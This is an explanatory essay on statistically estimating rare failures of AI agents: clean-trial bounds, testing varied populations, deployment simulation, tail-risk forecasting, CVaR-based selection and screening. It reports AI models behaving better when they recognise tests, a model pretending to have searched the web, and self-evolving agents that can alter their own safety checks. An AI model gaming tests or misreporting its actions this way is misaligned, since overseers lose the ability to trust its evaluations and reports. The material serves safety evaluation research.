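The comparison between varied and identical agents assumed known failure rates, but a developer has to estimate these rates from tests, and the most serious failures may be too rare to appear in any test. If none appear, the developer can still put an upper limit on how common they are likely to be, and can sometimes forecast them from near misses. During training, the program can also choose parents by their worst results instead of their average.

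### What a clean record proves

An agent that fails in a share p of tasks has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n independent trials without a failure. That chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After n clean trials, a developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and 1 in a million takes about three million.

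Drug safety specialists use the rule of three, which says that if a side effect never appears in a trial, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is about three divided by the number of patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require this calculation for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. The same arithmetic applies to language models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a test needs at least 299 prompts to have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing a model that responds harmfully 1 per cent of the time. AdvBench has enough prompts for that, with 520, but a perfect result on it can't rule out harm rates below about 0.6 per cent.

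A reported failure rate of zero means little without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audited AI developers' published test results, points out that "0%" may have been rounded down from a small nonzero rate.

The rule also depends on four conditions listed in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026): the trials must be independent, the tasks must resemble those the system will meet in use, the judge must recognise every failure, and the system must stay the same afterwards. Tests designed to find weaknesses usually fail the second condition. They find more faults, but the number of faults is a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing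 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

### Why varied agents cost more to test

If 100 agents are exact copies, the result of a trial on one applies to all of them. A developer can run 3,000 trials on a single copy or 30 on each. Either way, if there are no failures, the upper bound on every copy's failure rate is 0.1 per cent.

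If the agents differ, the same 3,000 trials limit only their average failure rate. Thirty clean trials of one agent are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent. If 99 agents never fail and the last fails in 5 per cent of tasks, the average is 0.05 per cent, well within the limit, but the bad agent has a 21 per cent chance of passing all 30 of its trials.

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an individual agent's rate is below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 trials, or 300,000 for all 100 agents. To be 95 per cent confident that all 100 are below the limit, the developer needs about 7,600 trials of each, or 760,000 in total.

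Medical researchers face a similar problem when they treat the same patients repeatedly. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* pooled three trials in which no child who received varnish had a related adverse event. Because one child's reactions may resemble each other, the researchers calculated the upper limit on the rate of such events for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. If 100 agents each complete 30 trials without a failure, the standard correction divides the total number of trials by 1 + 29ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results from the same agent. The upper limit on the average failure rate of the wider group these agents represent is then 0.1 per cent if ρ is 0, about 1.5 per cent if it is 0.5, and 3 per cent if it is 1. If ρ is 1, each agent always fails or never does, so 30 trials of an agent give no more information than one.

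Selection-based training keeps producing new agents to test. Fifty rounds of the eight-agent loop create 100 altered copies, so establishing an upper limit on each copy's failure rate would again take 300,000 trials, even though only eight agents exist at a time. A parent's clean record is some evidence that its offspring are safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often mutations break safe behaviour, which the developer usually doesn't know. Testing agents separately also misses failures that arise only when they interact.

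### Tests that resemble real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested language models at OpenAI on a much larger scale. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in all.

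When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. For disallowed content, it was right in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for a standard test made of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its largest error was for a model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, where the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2.

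Even this many conversations can't reveal the rarest failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a million, and if it does, someone still has to notice it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could then rule out only kinds that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. The 3/n rule alone would have given about 1 in 230,000.

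Models are also less likely to recognise realistic tests. A detector built on GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. Its results for simulated conversations were much closer to those for real ones. If agents behave better when they recognise a test, a clean record makes them look safer than they are. Selection could make this worse, because a variant that behaves well only during tests scores as highly as one that always does.

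### Forecasting failures that have not happened

A pass or fail result doesn't show how close the agent came to the other result. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability p that a given query will produce a harmful answer. Even when the model refuses every time in a test, p may be one in a million for one query and one in a hundred for another. The paper uses the highest values of p in a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of queries.

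They converted each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, their method assumes that at the high end

ln S = aψ + b

The program fits this straight line to the ten highest scores and extends it. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks −ln p by the same factor. In the invented example below, the exponent of ten falls from 6 to 4 between the first two rows, so the forecast multiplies the exponent by two-thirds in each later row.

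| How rare the query is | Probability of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and were within a factor of ten in 86 per cent of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, the error was larger, averaging 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight-line method.

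Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of any harmful answer. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled its answers, and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a fifth of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original, the original's rate of harmful answers is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method could estimate rates of that order from 500 samples.

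Their results also show that testing only one answer per request can miss much of a model's harmful behaviour. When a Llama model with 8 billion weights gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Harmless-looking changes in wording could alter the risk by several orders of magnitude. The method needs access to a model's weights, and the experiments covered single answers, not agents that take a series of actions.

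### When the tail changes shape

A straight line fitted to common risks predicts rare ones poorly if the tail bends or if a rare kind of input behaves differently from the rest. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the queries in deployment differ from those in the test, and their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test did.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined how such forecasts fail. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid, and about 0.15 per cent of the grids contained many traps. A test of 96 grids usually includes none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 includes about three on average. A forecast based only on the ordinary grids misses the worst results. On real toxic messages from users, the forecast also underestimated the probability of an offensive first word for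 all eleven language models tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum responded by training the model itself so that the forecast would fit. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 on the grids. But a model can become more predictable by behaving worse. In an early version of the password experiment, forecasts improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The final method prevented this by allowing the training signal only to lower risks.

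A forecast made for a parent agent may fail for its offspring, because a mutation can add a new kind of failure. Pooling scores from different agents can also make a forecast fail. If one agent in 100 has a much heavier tail than the others, only about ten of 1,000 pooled scores come from it, and a line fitted to the pool may describe only the other 99 agents.

Testers can also search for rare failures step by step and track their probability. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, started with random prompts, kept those that led to the most extreme answers, generated similar prompts, and repeated the process. If three steps each keep the worst tenth, and half of the final answers exceed the danger level, the estimated probability of exceeding it is 0.1³ × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. Their method needed as few as 200 evaluations to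 estimate how often models wrote excessively long or repetitive answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also concentrates its tests on inputs likely to cause errors, and reports a relative standard error of about 1 per cent for error rates between 0.1 and 0.01 per cent.

These searches avoid extrapolation, but their estimates hold only for the prompts they sample from. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating their own estimates as rates in actual use. The searches also work by provoking failures, so agents that can take actions need strict isolation during the searches.

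### Scoring agents by their worst results

The usual score is an average, which can hide a few disasters behind many good results. A program can instead rank agents by their single worst result or by a low percentile, such as the 5th. A third option is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the mean of the worst few per cent of results. *Return Capping* (2025) defines it as

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_x dx

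where VaR_x is the result at percentile x and α is the share of results that count. With 100 results and α = 0.05, CVaR is the mean of the worst five.

The table compares three invented agents on 100 tasks each.

| Agent | Results | Average | Worst | 5th percentile | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 on 97 tasks, 0 on 3 | 87.3 | 0 | 90 | 36 |
| B | 82 on 95 tasks, 60 on 5 | 80.9 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
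| C | 85 on 99 tasks, 10 on 1 | 84.3 | 10 | 85 | 70 |

A ranks first on average, despite three complete failures. It also ranks first at the 5th percentile, because that measure leaves out anything rarer than 1 in 20. B ranks first on worst result, and C, which fails badly but only once, ranks first on CVaR. A developer who can't accept even one bad failure would prefer B. CVaR is more suitable if the damage from failures adds up.

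None of these rules helps against harm that does not lower the score, so the program may also have to score safety, for example as a second objective.

Tail scores are also more sensitive to luck than averages. If C fails on 1 per cent of tasks, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 without a failure, in which case its CVaR is 85. Among ten such agents tested on separate tasks, at least one will almost certainly have no failures, and selection will favour it. The developer needs more tests to reduce this effect, as with inflated averages.

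DeepMind used a tail-aware comparison to train agents in XLand, a simulated world with a vast number of games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) explains that an average would hide failures on uncommon tasks, while the worst result would not show progress if some tasks were impossible. DeepMind divided each agent's score on a task by an estimate of the best achievable score, then compared agents at every percentile from 0 to 50. One agent counted as better than another only if it scored at least as well at all 51 points and better at one or more. By that rule, none of the three agents in the table is better than another, because each has the highest score at some percentile.

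The XLand program trained a population of agents and adjusted their training tasks to raise these percentiles. In XLand, a catastrophic failure meant earning no reward on a task, so the method was designed to build broad ability rather than prevent harm.

More recent programs have used CVaR, which gives a single number for ranking. *MORSE* (2025) calculated it from 500 simulated episodes for each member of an evolving population of supply-chain policies. *CVaR-RMD* (Cui and Niu, 2026) compared CVaR with the average, using a language model to rewrite code for packing boxes, planning delivery routes and scheduling factory work. Every candidate in a generation faced the same problems, which reduces the role of luck in comparing them.

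Over 15 runs, selection by CVaR lowered the mean loss in the worst tenth of cases by 5 to 6 per cent in all three areas. Average performance improved slightly in two areas and was almost unchanged in the third. On larger problems, the failure rate fell from 3.5 to 2.0 per cent. But these failures were crashes, timeouts and invalid solutions, so the study doesn't show that selection by CVaR reduces harmful actions.

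### Reducing mutation, screening offspring and freezing parts

A developer can lower the mutation rate late in training. Foxabbott's most successful run gradually shrank its mutations, but it measured only performance on a test problem. As a safety measure, this is a proposal based on arithmetic. In the earlier fifty-round example, suppose the chance of a fault per alteration is cut from 1 to 0.1 per cent for the last ten rounds. The chance that the fault ever appears then falls from 63 to 56 per cent, and the chance that a final agent carries it falls from about 11 to about 9 per cent. The gain is small because most alterations happen before the last ten rounds.

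Stopping mutation completely would help more with testing. If selection continues without it, copies of one agent soon fill the population, and 3,000 clean trials then cover them all. The developer can also complete the tests before the agent changes again. But the population can no longer adapt, which matters if its environment is still changing.

Screening applies a filter like the one described earlier to every altered copy before it can become a parent. The table shows how likely a screen is to detect a faulty copy and how much it costs to screen 100 copies.

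| Trials per copy | Total trials | Detects a copy that fails in 10% of tasks | Fails in 1% | Fails in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,000 | 96% | 26% | 3% |
| 300 | 30,000 | Practically 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 300,000 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% | 95% |

A short screening test catches the agents that fail often, so a developer could run one on every copy and save the long test for the agent that will be deployed. The screening tasks should change between rounds, or selection will favour variants that pass those particular tasks.

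Screens for basic function are already in use. Cui and Niu's program checks that each new piece of code compiles and has the right inputs and outputs, and penalises code that fails. The safety screen by So and colleagues worked in AppWorld, but they did not try it in a population of agents. For control policies, *SMC-ES* (2026) combines an evolution strategy with formal verification, which checks a policy against a mathematically precise requirement.

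Screening protects the outside world only if the agent can't reach it during the test. Williams and colleagues tried a way to isolate coding agents without making the test obvious, in which another language model simulated the responses of the agent's tools. When the simulator had access to the original code, past tool responses and read-only network services, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without that access, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

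Developers can also freeze the parts of an agent that matter for safety. Hintze and So and colleagues have tested forms of this on a small scale, with good results. Developers have to do this deliberately, because every component of a self-evolving agent can change, including the safety checks, as Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*.

Freezing could also reduce the amount of testing a varied population needs. If all 100 agents must send file deletions through the same external permission check, 3,000 clean trials of that check can cover the whole population, instead of 3,000 for each agent. But the trials must resemble the requests the agents will make, and a new variant may phrase its requests in ways no earlier agent did.
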